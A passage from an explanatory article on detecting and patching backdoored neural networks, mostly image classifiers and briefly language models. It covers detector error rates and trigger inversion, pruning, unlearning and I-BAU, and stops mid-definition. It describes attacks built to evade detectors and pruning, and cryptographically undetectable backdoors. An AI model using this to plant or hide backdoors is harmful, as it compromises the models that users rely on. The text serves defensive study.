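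MM-BD can flag a clean model if one class had far more training images than the others. It is also less reliable when the backdoor is weak. In one series of tests, it detected all ten models when the trigger worked 94% of the time, but only six of ten when it worked 65% of the time. An attacker who controls the training and knows about the detector can also train the network to have ordinary-looking margins. Wang, Xiang and colleagues built one such model, with a trigger that worked 96% of the time. The model passed the test easily, with $p = 0.34$, though the extra training took almost 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for an ordinary model.

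Other detectors look for statistical anomalies in the weights, without running any images through the network. TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, compared this approach with trigger inversion over several years of competitive tests. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes weight analysis as fast and most effective on small models when the tester has a reference set of other models, but much less effective on large ones. It calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Inversion or MM-BD is the more realistic choice for a user who has one model and nothing to compare it with.

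### Results on stealthier attacks

Detectors do much worse against recent attacks designed to avoid them. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 20 infected CIFAR-10 models at each of three poisoning rates (the share of training images the attacker alters). The triggers worked at least 92% of the time. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of the 20 models at a poisoning rate of 5%, 2 at 1%, and 1 at 0.5%. A detector that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would also flag one model in 20 on average.

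Newer methods were not much better. FeatureRE and Unicorn, which search for triggers in the network's internal activity as well as in the image, found none of the 60 models. BTI-DBF, the best overall, found 11.

The attack in Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), *IU*, targets all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with a separate, nearly invisible trigger for each. The detector MM-BD classified all three infected models as clean, with $p$ between 0.075 and 0.129, and so did a second detector, BARBIE. The triggers in these models worked between 72% and 94% of the time.

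Wang, Xiang and colleagues had anticipated this problem. When every class is a target, there are no uninfected classes left to provide a normal margin for comparison. They found that the margins of such models still differ clearly from those of clean models, so a user with several clean classifiers for the same task could use them to set a threshold that works. But they assume that the user has no clean classifier, because anyone who had one could use it instead of the suspect model.

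Inversion can also fail by finding too many triggers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which adapts cryptographic ways of making backdoors undetectable, tested the inversion detector SmoothInv. SmoothInv found effective triggers for classes the attacker had not targeted, so it couldn't reliably identify the real target.

Detection works better when the detector suits the model and the attack. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies trigger inversion to image classifiers adapted from CLIP, using images from outside the classifier's own task. The method distinguished clean from infected models in most of its tests, and one of the three models it misclassified was clean. The paper recommends using at least 1,000 images. The recovered triggers' success rate fell by 5–10% with 500 images and by 50–60% with 100. A user with a very small validation set may therefore need to collect more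 images, although these don't have to be labelled examples of the task.

These experiments show that a detector's success rate depends heavily on the attack, and the user doesn't know which attack was used. They don't show how common such attacks are. The researchers chose these attacks because they are hard to detect, and a less careful attacker might still use a white square.

### What a verdict means

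Suppose an organisation tests 1,000 downloaded models, of which 1% are infected. Its detector flags 90% of infected models (its sensitivity) and 5% of clean ones. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 infected models and about 49 of the 990 clean ones. Of the about 58 models flagged, only 9, or roughly 15%, are infected.

In general, if $p$ is now the share of models that are infected, $s$ the sensitivity and $a$ the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged model is infected is

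$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + a\,(1 - p)}$$

The next table applies the formula to error rates from the MM-BD paper, again for 1,000 models with 10 infected.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Models flagged | Share of flagged models that are infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 58 | 15% |
| MM-BD, threshold 0.05 | 91.3% | 11.3% | 121 | 8% |
| MM-BD, threshold 0.01 | 85.3% | 6.7% | 75 | 11% |
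| Neural Cleanse, small patches | 96.7% | 43.3% | 438 | 2% |

A low false alarm rate matters more here than high sensitivity, because there are many more clean models than infected ones. MM-BD's strictest threshold gave no false alarms in the tests, but the true false alarm rate is unlikely to be zero. Even a rate of 0.5% would produce about five false alarms among the 990 clean models.

The published rate may also not apply to the user's model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector for language models raised no false alarms on clean models trained with the usual settings, but it flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings. Rescaling the scores fixed the problem. However, a user who downloads a model often doesn't know how the supplier trained it, and might not realise that the scores need rescaling.

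A user who rejects every flagged model in the example will discard five or six clean models for each infected one. That may be sensible if similar models are free to download, because replacing all 58 flagged models would get rid of nine backdoors, and fewer than one of the replacements would be infected on average. But a user with a single flagged model and no substitute would have about an 85% chance of giving up a clean model by rejecting it. This user has reason to investigate further, for example by examining the recovered trigger, and could also patch the flagged label. When Wang and colleagues patched the labels that their test had wrongly flagged, clean accuracy fell by less than 1%, so a false alarm does much less harm if the user patches the model than if they reject it.

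The 1% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. A user with a specific reason for suspicion should start from a higher one. If the chance of infection was already 50%, perhaps because the model had misclassified several signs with the same sticker, a positive result from the same detector would raise that to 95%.

Running a second detector also helps if the two make different mistakes. In the example, if a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 77% of the models flagged by both would be infected. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, because a very distinctive class can mislead several detectors at once, as Yang and colleagues' explanation implies. Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can have "natural Trojans", weaknesses that come from misleading patterns in the training data and that an attacker could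 exploit like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but not evidence of tampering.

A negative result can be just as hard to interpret. In the example, only one of the roughly 940 models that pass is infected, but that assumes a sensitivity of 90%. Against the attack that Xu and colleagues designed, Neural Cleanse caught 8 of 60 models, a sensitivity of 13%. If all ten infected models contained that kind of backdoor, about nine would pass, and passing the test would lower a model's chance of being infected only from 1% to 0.9%.

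## What does a recovered trigger let the user do?

When trigger inversion flags a label, it also gives the user the pattern it found for that label. The user otherwise has no triggered images, as Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) also assume in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. The user can paste the pattern onto clean images to make triggered ones, then use these to build an input filter, find neurons worth switching off, or train the network to ignore the pattern.

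These measures stop the attacker only if the recovered trigger affects the network in much the same way as the original.

### How closely the two triggers match

Wang and colleagues compared recovered and original triggers in six infected models. They had infected four of the models themselves with the BadNets method, as in the road-sign example. Another group had infected the other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, using the Trojan Attack. In this method, the attacker starts with a trained network, designs a trigger that makes particular neurons respond as strongly as possible, and then trains the network further to tie those neurons to the target label.

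In all six models, the recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, about as often as the original. The next table compares the two triggers in other ways. Size is the L1 norm of the mask. The last column shows overlap in neurons. Wang and colleagues listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, then divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one.

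| Model | Original size | Recovered size | Times smaller | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 81% |
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 | 1.1 | 89% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 1.1 | 58% |
| PubFig (65 faces) | 576 | 171.1 | 3.4 | 78% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 11.2 | 10% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 6.3 | 12% |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour images many were not white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, so a slightly different pattern may work better than the attacker's. The search also penalises large triggers, so it drops pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

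In the two Trojan models, the recovered triggers differed from the originals in position and appearance. Wang and colleagues describe both recovered triggers as at least an order of magnitude smaller than the originals, but their figures support this only for Trojan Square. They think the Trojan Attack also changes neurons that it doesn't target, so that many different patterns can set off the backdoor. The search then finds the smallest of these patterns, which need not resemble the attacker's.

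The recovered trigger also activated the neurons most relevant to the backdoor less strongly than the original did. In the road-sign model, their average activity was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the original. In Trojan Square, the averages were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the recovered trigger produced less than half the activity of the original.

A recovered pattern can also reliably cause misclassification without being a version of the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the 2019 inversion method to two infected models that recognise celebrities. The recovered patterns caused misclassification 99% of the time, but the method tended to produce the target person's facial features instead of the trigger, which is another example of the problem of distinctive classes.

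Sun and colleagues also report that when the trigger was a pattern of stripes over the whole road sign, the recovered trigger worked only 8% of the time. They were testing a rival to their own method and may not have tuned their version of it well. Even when the trigger was a small square on road signs, the recovered trigger worked only 71% of the time, far below what Wang and colleagues achieved.

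*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes a recovered pattern that indicated the wrong label. The infected model was a version of CLIP with a wave pattern as its trigger. A recovered patch made the model answer "television" every time, but the clean original gave the same answer. The researchers found the attacker's target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' outputs on triggered images. A user who has adapted a well-known public model could make the same comparison if they trust the public copy, but someone with a one-off model has nothing to compare it with.

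### Filtering inputs

The filter in Wang and colleagues' paper uses the 1% of neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. For each new input, it averages the activity of these neurons and rejects the input if the average is above a threshold. The user sets the threshold with clean images. For a false alarm rate of 5%, a user with 500 clean images would choose the value that 25 of them exceed.

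At that false alarm rate, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of images with the original trigger in each of the BadNets models. It missed 4.3% in one Trojan model and 28.5% in the other, and many more when Wang and colleagues lowered the rate. The small neuron overlap probably explains the difference, because the filter monitored neurons that the attacker's trigger mostly didn't depend on.

Missing 28.5% of triggered images is a bigger problem if the attacker can try more than once. An attacker who submits three triggered images would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. A system that reads 10,000 clean signs a day would also wrongly reject about 500 of them.

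### Switching off neurons

The user can also use the recovered trigger to prune the network, which means setting the output of some neurons to zero. The user picks a layer and measures how much more active each neuron is on images with the recovered trigger than on clean ones, then prunes neurons one by one, starting with the largest difference, until the recovered trigger stops working.

On the road-sign model, switching off 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly 0. Clean accuracy fell by 5.06 percentage points, or about 640 extra mistakes on the 12,630 test images. Wang and colleagues had found that the top 1% of neurons were enough to run the backdoor even with all the others switched off. They attribute the need to switch off many more to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still carry the signal when the most important ones are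 gone.

The results of pruning depend heavily on which layer is pruned. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face model has only 160 neurons, and many of them are used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning there reduced the ASR to 1.6% but also cut clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Wang and colleagues tried other layers and got the best results from the last convolutional layer, which is earlier in the network. Pruning at most 8% of the neurons there brought the ASR below 1% in all four BadNets models, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points.

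A user could run the same comparison between layers. It requires only clean accuracy and the success rate of the recovered trigger, and most of the work is running images through the network, which takes little compute.

The weak point is the rule for when to stop pruning, because it relies on the recovered trigger as a guide to the original. This worked on the road signs, where the success rates of the two triggers fell together. On Trojan Square, the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time after pruning. The neurons used by the two triggers overlapped by 10%, so pruning removed neurons that the recovered trigger relied on and left most of those that the original used.

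### Unlearning the trigger

Unlearning changes the weights by further training instead of switching neurons off. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample of the training images and pasted the recovered trigger onto 20% of them, keeping the correct labels, so a stop sign with a white square in the corner was still labelled as a stop sign. They then trained the infected network on the whole sample for one epoch, a single pass through the images.

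They also ran the same procedure with the attacker's original trigger, which a real user wouldn't have, and with clean images alone. The percentages in the table are the success rates of the original trigger.

| Model | Before patching | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Road signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
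| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The gap between the second and fourth columns of percentages shows how much identifying the trigger improves a patch. Fine-tuning on clean images barely weakened the backdoors in the BadNets models, but adding the recovered trigger to a fifth of the images lowered the ASR by a further 87 to 96 points. The gap is only about 7 points for Trojan Square and zero for Trojan Watermark.

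Wang and colleagues explain this by how each attack changes the network. The Trojan Attack depends on a few carefully adjusted neurons, which ordinary training soon disturbs. BadNets adjusts every layer, and training on clean images does not push the network to undo the changes. So an accurate trigger mattered least for the backdoors whose recovered triggers were least accurate. A user can't count on this, because they don't know which kind of backdoor they have.

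The table covers only one pass of training with one set of settings, so it shows how much the trigger helps when the user does very little training. A defender without a trigger may be able to make up some of the difference with longer or harsher fine-tuning on clean images, which did better on handwritten digits in *Neural Trojans*.

Unlearning did little harm to clean accuracy. The largest fall was on the road signs, from 96.51% to 92.91%, but training on clean images alone lowered it slightly more, to 92.02%, so the trigger doesn't seem to be the cause. In the Trojan models, clean accuracy rose by 7 to 8 points. The attack had lowered their accuracy from 77.2%, and the extra training repaired the damage.

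Unlearning may leave part of the backdoor in place even when it uses the attacker's own trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this unlearning reduced the success of most original triggers to near chance, but other patterns could still push images to the target label. The researchers had to compute these patterns separately for each image, so they are much less convenient for an attacker than a sticker.

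### How good the recovered trigger has to be

Pruning failed on Trojan Square with the same recovered trigger that worked well for unlearning. This suggests that unlearning can work even when the recovered trigger is a fairly poor match for the real one. Sun and colleagues cite similar evidence from earlier work, in which unlearning with randomly generated images as triggers brought the ASR below 30%, as long as the defender knew the target label.

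Patching still seems to work better when the recovered trigger is closer to the original. When Sun and colleagues patched models with triggers that their own method had recovered, the ASR afterwards was between 0.04% and 2.60%. For six of the attacks, they also measured the average pixel difference between the recovered trigger and the original, and each closer match left a lower ASR. But six attacks is a small sample, and the two worst results were both for stripes across the whole image, which may be harder to unlearn for other reasons.

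A user probably cares more about whether the recovered pattern is related to the backdoor than about the difference between 0.04% and 2.60%. If the search had returned "television" and the user had patched that label, they would have fixed an ordinary weakness of the model, and the result would not have shown that the attacker's trigger was still there.

### The data these patches used

These patches used many clean images from the original training data, which a user with only a validation set doesn't have. The usual 10% sample was about 3,500 images for the road signs and about 260,000 for each Trojan model, and Wang and colleagues used all 5,850 images for PubFig. A user with 500 validation images of road signs would have about 12 per class, and would put the trigger on 100 images in total. They would also want to keep some validation images back to measure clean accuracy after patching.

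A smaller set might also work. Wang and colleagues write that unlearning is generally insensitive to the amount of training data and to the share of images with the trigger, although they give no figures. Their detector also worked with images that the network had not trained on. But they didn't repeat the patching experiments with such images, so the results in the table don't directly apply to a user who has only a validation set. The most likely problem for that user is a loss of clean accuracy.

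### Several triggers for one label

An attacker can train several triggers for the same label, but each run of the search returns only one pattern per label. Wang and colleagues tested this by training nine white-square triggers into the road-sign model, placed in the corners, along the edges and in the centre. Each worked more than 90% of the time.

As they expected, one round of detection and patching dealt with only one of the squares. But after three rounds, all nine worked less than 5% of the time, so some of the later patching must have carried over to squares that the search had not recovered. It may have carried over because the squares differed only in position. Nine triggers with nothing in common might take more rounds. The other three BadNets models gave similar results, with every trigger working less than 5% of the time.

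A user wouldn't know how many triggers there were. They could carry on until the detector stopped flagging the label, but the detector can miss a backdoor that still works. Running an extra round or two would be a sensible precaution, though it would take more computation and might reduce clean accuracy.

### Could an attacker make a trigger impossible to recover?

The triggers discussed so far have been fixed patterns, but a trigger can also be a rule that many different inputs satisfy, such as being written in a particular style. Blocking individual examples of such a trigger doesn't help much, because the attacker can always produce new ones, so the user needs to recover the rule.

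Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could install a rule that nobody else can work out. Digital signatures have this property, since only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, however many examples other people have seen. Kaneko proves that an attacker can't do this if the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled observations of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule.

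The proof is short. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ satisfies the attacker's rule and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a network on a sample $S$ of inputs, each labelled according to $V$. Let $B$ be a check of whether the backdoor activates on an input. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

is a classifier that predicts whether $x$ carries the trigger. If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and activates by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the classifier's error is at most

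$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]$$

Suppose that 10% of inputs carry the trigger, and that the backdoor fails to activate on 3% of those and activates by mistake on 0.1% of the rest. Using the backdoor's activation to classify inputs as triggered or not would then give the wrong answer on about 0.4% of them. The network learned the rule for recognizing the trigger from examples, so a defender with a similar sample could learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

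Kaneko's main theorem also gives a general estimate of how many observations a defender needs. To reconstruct the rule with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have a number of observations on the order of

$$\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ measures how many different rules the defender's type of network can represent. For large language models, $d$ is so big that the estimate is of little practical use, and the comparison with the attacker's sample is more informative.

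These results depend on several assumptions. The attacker's rule must affect training only through the labels, so the network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training cannot depend on the rule. The training inputs must come from the same mix of inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work. The defender must have everything needed to run the model, including its weights, and must know the training procedure but need not know the rule. For the general estimate, the defender's type of network must be able to represent the rule, and there must be a practical way to fit that network to data. Finally, the defender must have a random sample from the attacker's mix of inputs, with each input correctly marked as triggered or not.

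A validation set doesn't meet the last assumption. None of its images carry the trigger, so all of them are correctly marked "not triggered". The marks would be the same if the trigger were a white square in the bottom right corner, if it were a yellow square in the top left, or if there were no backdoor at all. 50,000 clean images would rule out these possibilities no better than 500. In the road-sign example, a sample like the attacker's would have about 35,000 images, around 3,500 of them with the white square. A user who had those 3,500 could use them to unlearn the backdoor directly, without reconstructing the trigger.

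Kaneko accepts that having the weights doesn't in itself provide such examples. According to the theorem, no further computational barrier remains once the defender has those examples. The theorem covers only reconstruction, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting or removing a backdoor.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters support the theory. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker's rule checked one secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, which makes it very hard to learn. On this rule, attackers and defenders both scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples,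 but the backdoor did not work on new inputs.

Another experiment is closer to the user's situation, because the defender got the observations from the infected model itself. The trigger was one to ten strings of text that all had to be present. The defender used trigger inversion to suggest inputs that might set off the backdoor, mixed these with ordinary text, and ran the model on the mixture to see which inputs set it off. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct marks. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The user can make up for the missing observations by searching, but only if the trigger is fairly simple.

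The theorem doesn't cover attackers who have other ways to put the rule into the network. An attacker who writes the weights directly, or who controls the random numbers used in training, can build a backdoor with cryptographic protection, and Kaneko lists published examples of both. Unlike a data-poisoning attacker, a supply-chain attacker can do these things, so a user facing one may have the complete weights and still be unable to recover the trigger.

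Real triggered inputs can also come from deliberate testing or from investigating a past attack. If a road-sign reader makes a strange mistake, the photograph is worth keeping. One image is far short of the sample in the theorem, but it may show a sticker that the user can copy onto clean images and train the network to unlearn, as with a recovered trigger.

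## How does a patch work when the trigger is unknown?

Without the trigger, a user still has the network's weights and some clean images, but the images don't directly show which weights to change. Each patch in this section therefore relies on an assumption about how a network stores a backdoor or how a trigger affects the network, and can fail against attacks that violate that assumption.

### Removing the quiet neurons

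In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues noticed that triggered images activated some neurons that were almost inactive on clean images. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in backdoored face and speech recognition networks. They took it to mean that large networks have spare capacity, which a backdoor can use without disturbing the main task. Fine-Pruning is meant to remove that spare capacity.

The user runs the validation images through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They switch off the least active neuron, check clean accuracy, and repeat. They stop when accuracy falls by a chosen amount (4% in the experiments), then fine-tune the network on clean images to recover accuracy.

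Liu and colleagues describe three rough phases of pruning. Pruning first removes neurons that are inactive on every image, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, so the ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it removes neurons that the network uses for clean images, and clean accuracy drops. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the ASR fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, but can prune until clean accuracy drops to make sure the second phase is over.

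A network with four neurons shows when this works. Suppose that it sorts road signs into stop signs and speed limit signs. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the activities of the neurons, the network computes

$$S = 3a_3 + 3a_4 - a_1 - a_2$$

and answers "speed limit" when $S$ is positive. The table gives the activities for two versions of the network, each with a backdoor that turns stop signs into speed limit signs.

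| Image | Neuron 1 (red areas) | Neuron 2 (eight-sided outline) | Neuron 3 (digits) | Neuron 4 | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Clean speed limit sign | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +5 |
| Stop sign with trigger, version A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Stop sign with trigger, version B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | +3 |

With equal numbers of each sign, the four neurons' average activities on clean images are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. Neuron 4 is the least active, so the user prunes it first. In version A, neuron 4 carries the backdoor, so pruning it returns the triggered stop sign's score to −6. The scores of the clean images don't change.

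In version B, the trigger works by making the digit neuron respond more strongly than real digits do. Pruning neuron 4 doesn't disable the trigger. Pruning neuron 3, the next quietest, does, but it also lowers the score of a clean speed limit sign from +5 to −1. The network then classifies every sign as a stop sign, and clean accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A user who monitors accuracy will restore neuron 3, which also restores the backdoor.

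An attacker can create version B on purpose, as Liu and colleagues did with a pruning-aware attack. They trained a clean network, pruned its silent neurons, and trained the remaining ones on poisoned data, so that the backdoor had to share neurons with the main task. They then put the pruned neurons back as decoys and lowered their biases to keep them silent. When they pruned the infected face-recognition network, the ASR began to fall only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%.

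### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning has the opposite strengths. In the four-neuron network, each training step changes the weight $w_k$ on neuron $k$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S}\, a_k$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. In version A, neuron 4 has an activity of zero on every clean image, so its gradient is zero too, and fine-tuning leaves its weight at 3. In version B, clean speed limit signs activate neuron 3, so fine-tuning can change its weight. If the weight fell from 3 to 1.5, the clean speed limit sign would score +2 and the triggered stop sign −1.5, and both answers would be right.

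But the clean images don't push the weight down, because a higher weight would classify them just as well. So although fine-tuning can remove a shared backdoor, only experiments can show whether it does. Liu and colleagues measured the ASR after fine-tuning alone and after pruning followed by fine-tuning.

| Network and attack | No patch | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
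| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs, pruning-aware attack | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The combination did better in all four cases, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. In the road-sign attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, so the attack success rate is harder to lower. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful graphics cards.

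Some results don't fit the explanation well. On the speech network, fine-tuning alone did worse against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one, although the explanation implies it should have done better. On the face-recognition network, fine-tuning removed the ordinary backdoor completely, which it couldn't have done if it had left the backdoor's weights unchanged. Real neurons are probably seldom as silent as neuron 4.

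Liu and colleagues also accept that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning never removes the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but patching would then amount to retraining on a small dataset.

### Finding the neurons that are easily disturbed

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, use a different test to choose which neurons to prune. They change the neurons slightly and see which changes cause mistakes on clean images. They assume that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive, because a small change can activate them without the trigger.

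A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Wu and Wang multiply the weights by $1+\delta$ and the bias by $1+\xi$, where $\delta$ and $\xi$ are between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Suppose a clean image's weighted inputs add up to 1.0 and the bias is −1.2. The total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the total can rise to $1.4 \times 1.0 - 0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.68$, and the neuron fires. If the neuron is part of a backdoor, it now pushes the clean image towards the target label.

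Wu and Wang saw this happen in whole networks when they searched for the disturbance that raised the loss most on clean CIFAR-10 images. For the same $\epsilon$, infected networks made more mistakes than a clean one, and in most of those mistakes they predicted the attacker's label.

To decide which neurons to remove, the method gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, which scales its weights. It then looks for the masks that minimise

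$$\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi\, \in [-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

where $L$ is the average loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by its own factor. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate even under the worst disturbance, which is easier if the masks of the sensitive neurons are close to zero. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the second term had four times the weight of the first.

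All the masks start at 1. In each of 2,000 rounds, the method takes one step towards the worst disturbance and then adjusts the masks. Finally, it removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and keeps the others at full strength. It doesn't retrain any weights. ResNet-18, the network in most of the tests, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few enough masks to learn from a small validation set.

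Wu and Wang used 500 clean images that the infected networks had not trained on, and reduced the ASR from at least 92% to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average and by 3.5 points in the worst case. For one attack, the method removed 233 neurons, just under 5% of the total. Fine-Pruning usually removes far more, because most silent neurons are harmless.

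A more thorough search for disturbances can make the patch worse. Against a trigger that blends another picture into the image, Wu and Wang got an ASR of 0.46% with one search step per round, but 31% with ten. At such a large $\epsilon$, the longer search made too many useful neurons look suspicious, and the method could no longer separate them from the backdoor neurons. Clean accuracy was still 94%, so a user could not have detected the failure from it. Wu and Wang suggest that users plant a known backdoor in their own model and tune the patch's settings on it. A fairly wide range of settings worked in their tests, although one small network needed a lower $\epsilon$.

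### Training against the worst shared change

Neither kind of pruning searches for anything like a trigger. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, do search for one, but use it only to train the network. Their method, I-BAU, makes no assumption about which neurons hold the backdoor. It assumes that some change to the input, no larger than a set limit, causes mistakes on images in general, as a trigger does. The aim is to find the weights

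$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \;\max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the clean images and their labels. The inner maximisation searches for the pixel change $\delta$, of size at most $C$, that most raises the average loss when the user adds it to every image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low even with this change.

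The same $\delta$ has to work on all the images. If each image had its own, this would be ordinary adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples. The user doesn't know the attacker's target label, so the search raises the loss for the correct labels, which lets a single search cover every possible target. If $\delta$ activates an inactive backdoor neuron, it gives that neuron's weights a gradient, which clean images could not do in version A of the four-neuron network.

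A simple approach is to find a good $\delta$, train against it for a step, find a new one, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing method for finding shared changes, and the ASR fell slowly and erratically. This was partly because of the search, and partly because the training step ignored that changing the weights also changes the worst $\delta$. A user can ignore this effect when the search has found the true maximum, but in practice users stop the search early.

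The implicit hypergradient corrects for this. Write $H(\delta, \theta)$ for the average loss and $\delta(\theta)$ for the change that the search returns. The full gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta H + \big(\nabla \delta(\theta)\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H, \qquad \nabla \delta(\theta) \approx -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} H\big)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\delta\theta} H$$

The first term is the effect of the weights with $\delta$ held fixed, and the second is their effect through $\delta$. The formula for $\nabla\delta(\theta)$ is exact only where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, and Zeng and colleagues use it as an approximation elsewhere. They compute it with an iterative solver because the matrix is far too large to invert directly.

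For a one-dimensional example, let $H = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ and $\theta = 2$. The worst $\delta$ is 2, and the loss at the worst $\delta$ grows at a rate of 2 as $\theta$ increases. If the search stops halfway, at $\delta = 1$, the first term alone gives a gradient of 1, half the right value. The second term multiplies $\nabla\delta(\theta) = 1$ by $\nabla_\delta H = 2 - 1 = 1$, which adds the missing 1. The correction is exact here because $H$ is quadratic. A network's loss is not quadratic, but a partial correction can still make training steadier.

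Zeng and colleagues tested how much data I-BAU needs on a CIFAR-10 network with the Trojan Watermark backdoor. Before patching, the network's clean accuracy was 84.9% and the trigger worked 99.96% of the time.

| Clean images | Clean accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 7.0% |
| 500 | 80.1% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.0% |

Even with 100 images, or about ten per class, I-BAU removed most of the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy by eight points. The patched network was still far more accurate than the ones Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on similarly few images. The table covers only one attack, which Wang and colleagues had removed from a face-recognition model by fine-tuning on clean images alone. It was harder to remove here, where Fine-Pruning with the same 100 images left an ASR of 97.8%.

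I-BAU also worked when the attacker had many targets, a case in which the outlier test for trigger sizes tends to fail. Zeng and colleagues trained seven triggers, each with its own target label, into a road-sign network. I-BAU reduced their average ASR from 99% to 4%, with clean accuracy at 99%. Against the same attack on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR to 13%, but accuracy dropped from 86% to 77%.

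In their main CIFAR-10 tests, Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy matched that of the best rival method. This makes the comparison fair, but a user has no rival result to use as a stopping point. They have to decide how much accuracy to give up without seeing how much of the backdoor that removes.

### Reconstructing what the trigger does inside the network

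A trigger changes pixels, but what matters to the final answer is how it changes the activity inside the network. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, the trigger-activated change, or TAC, is

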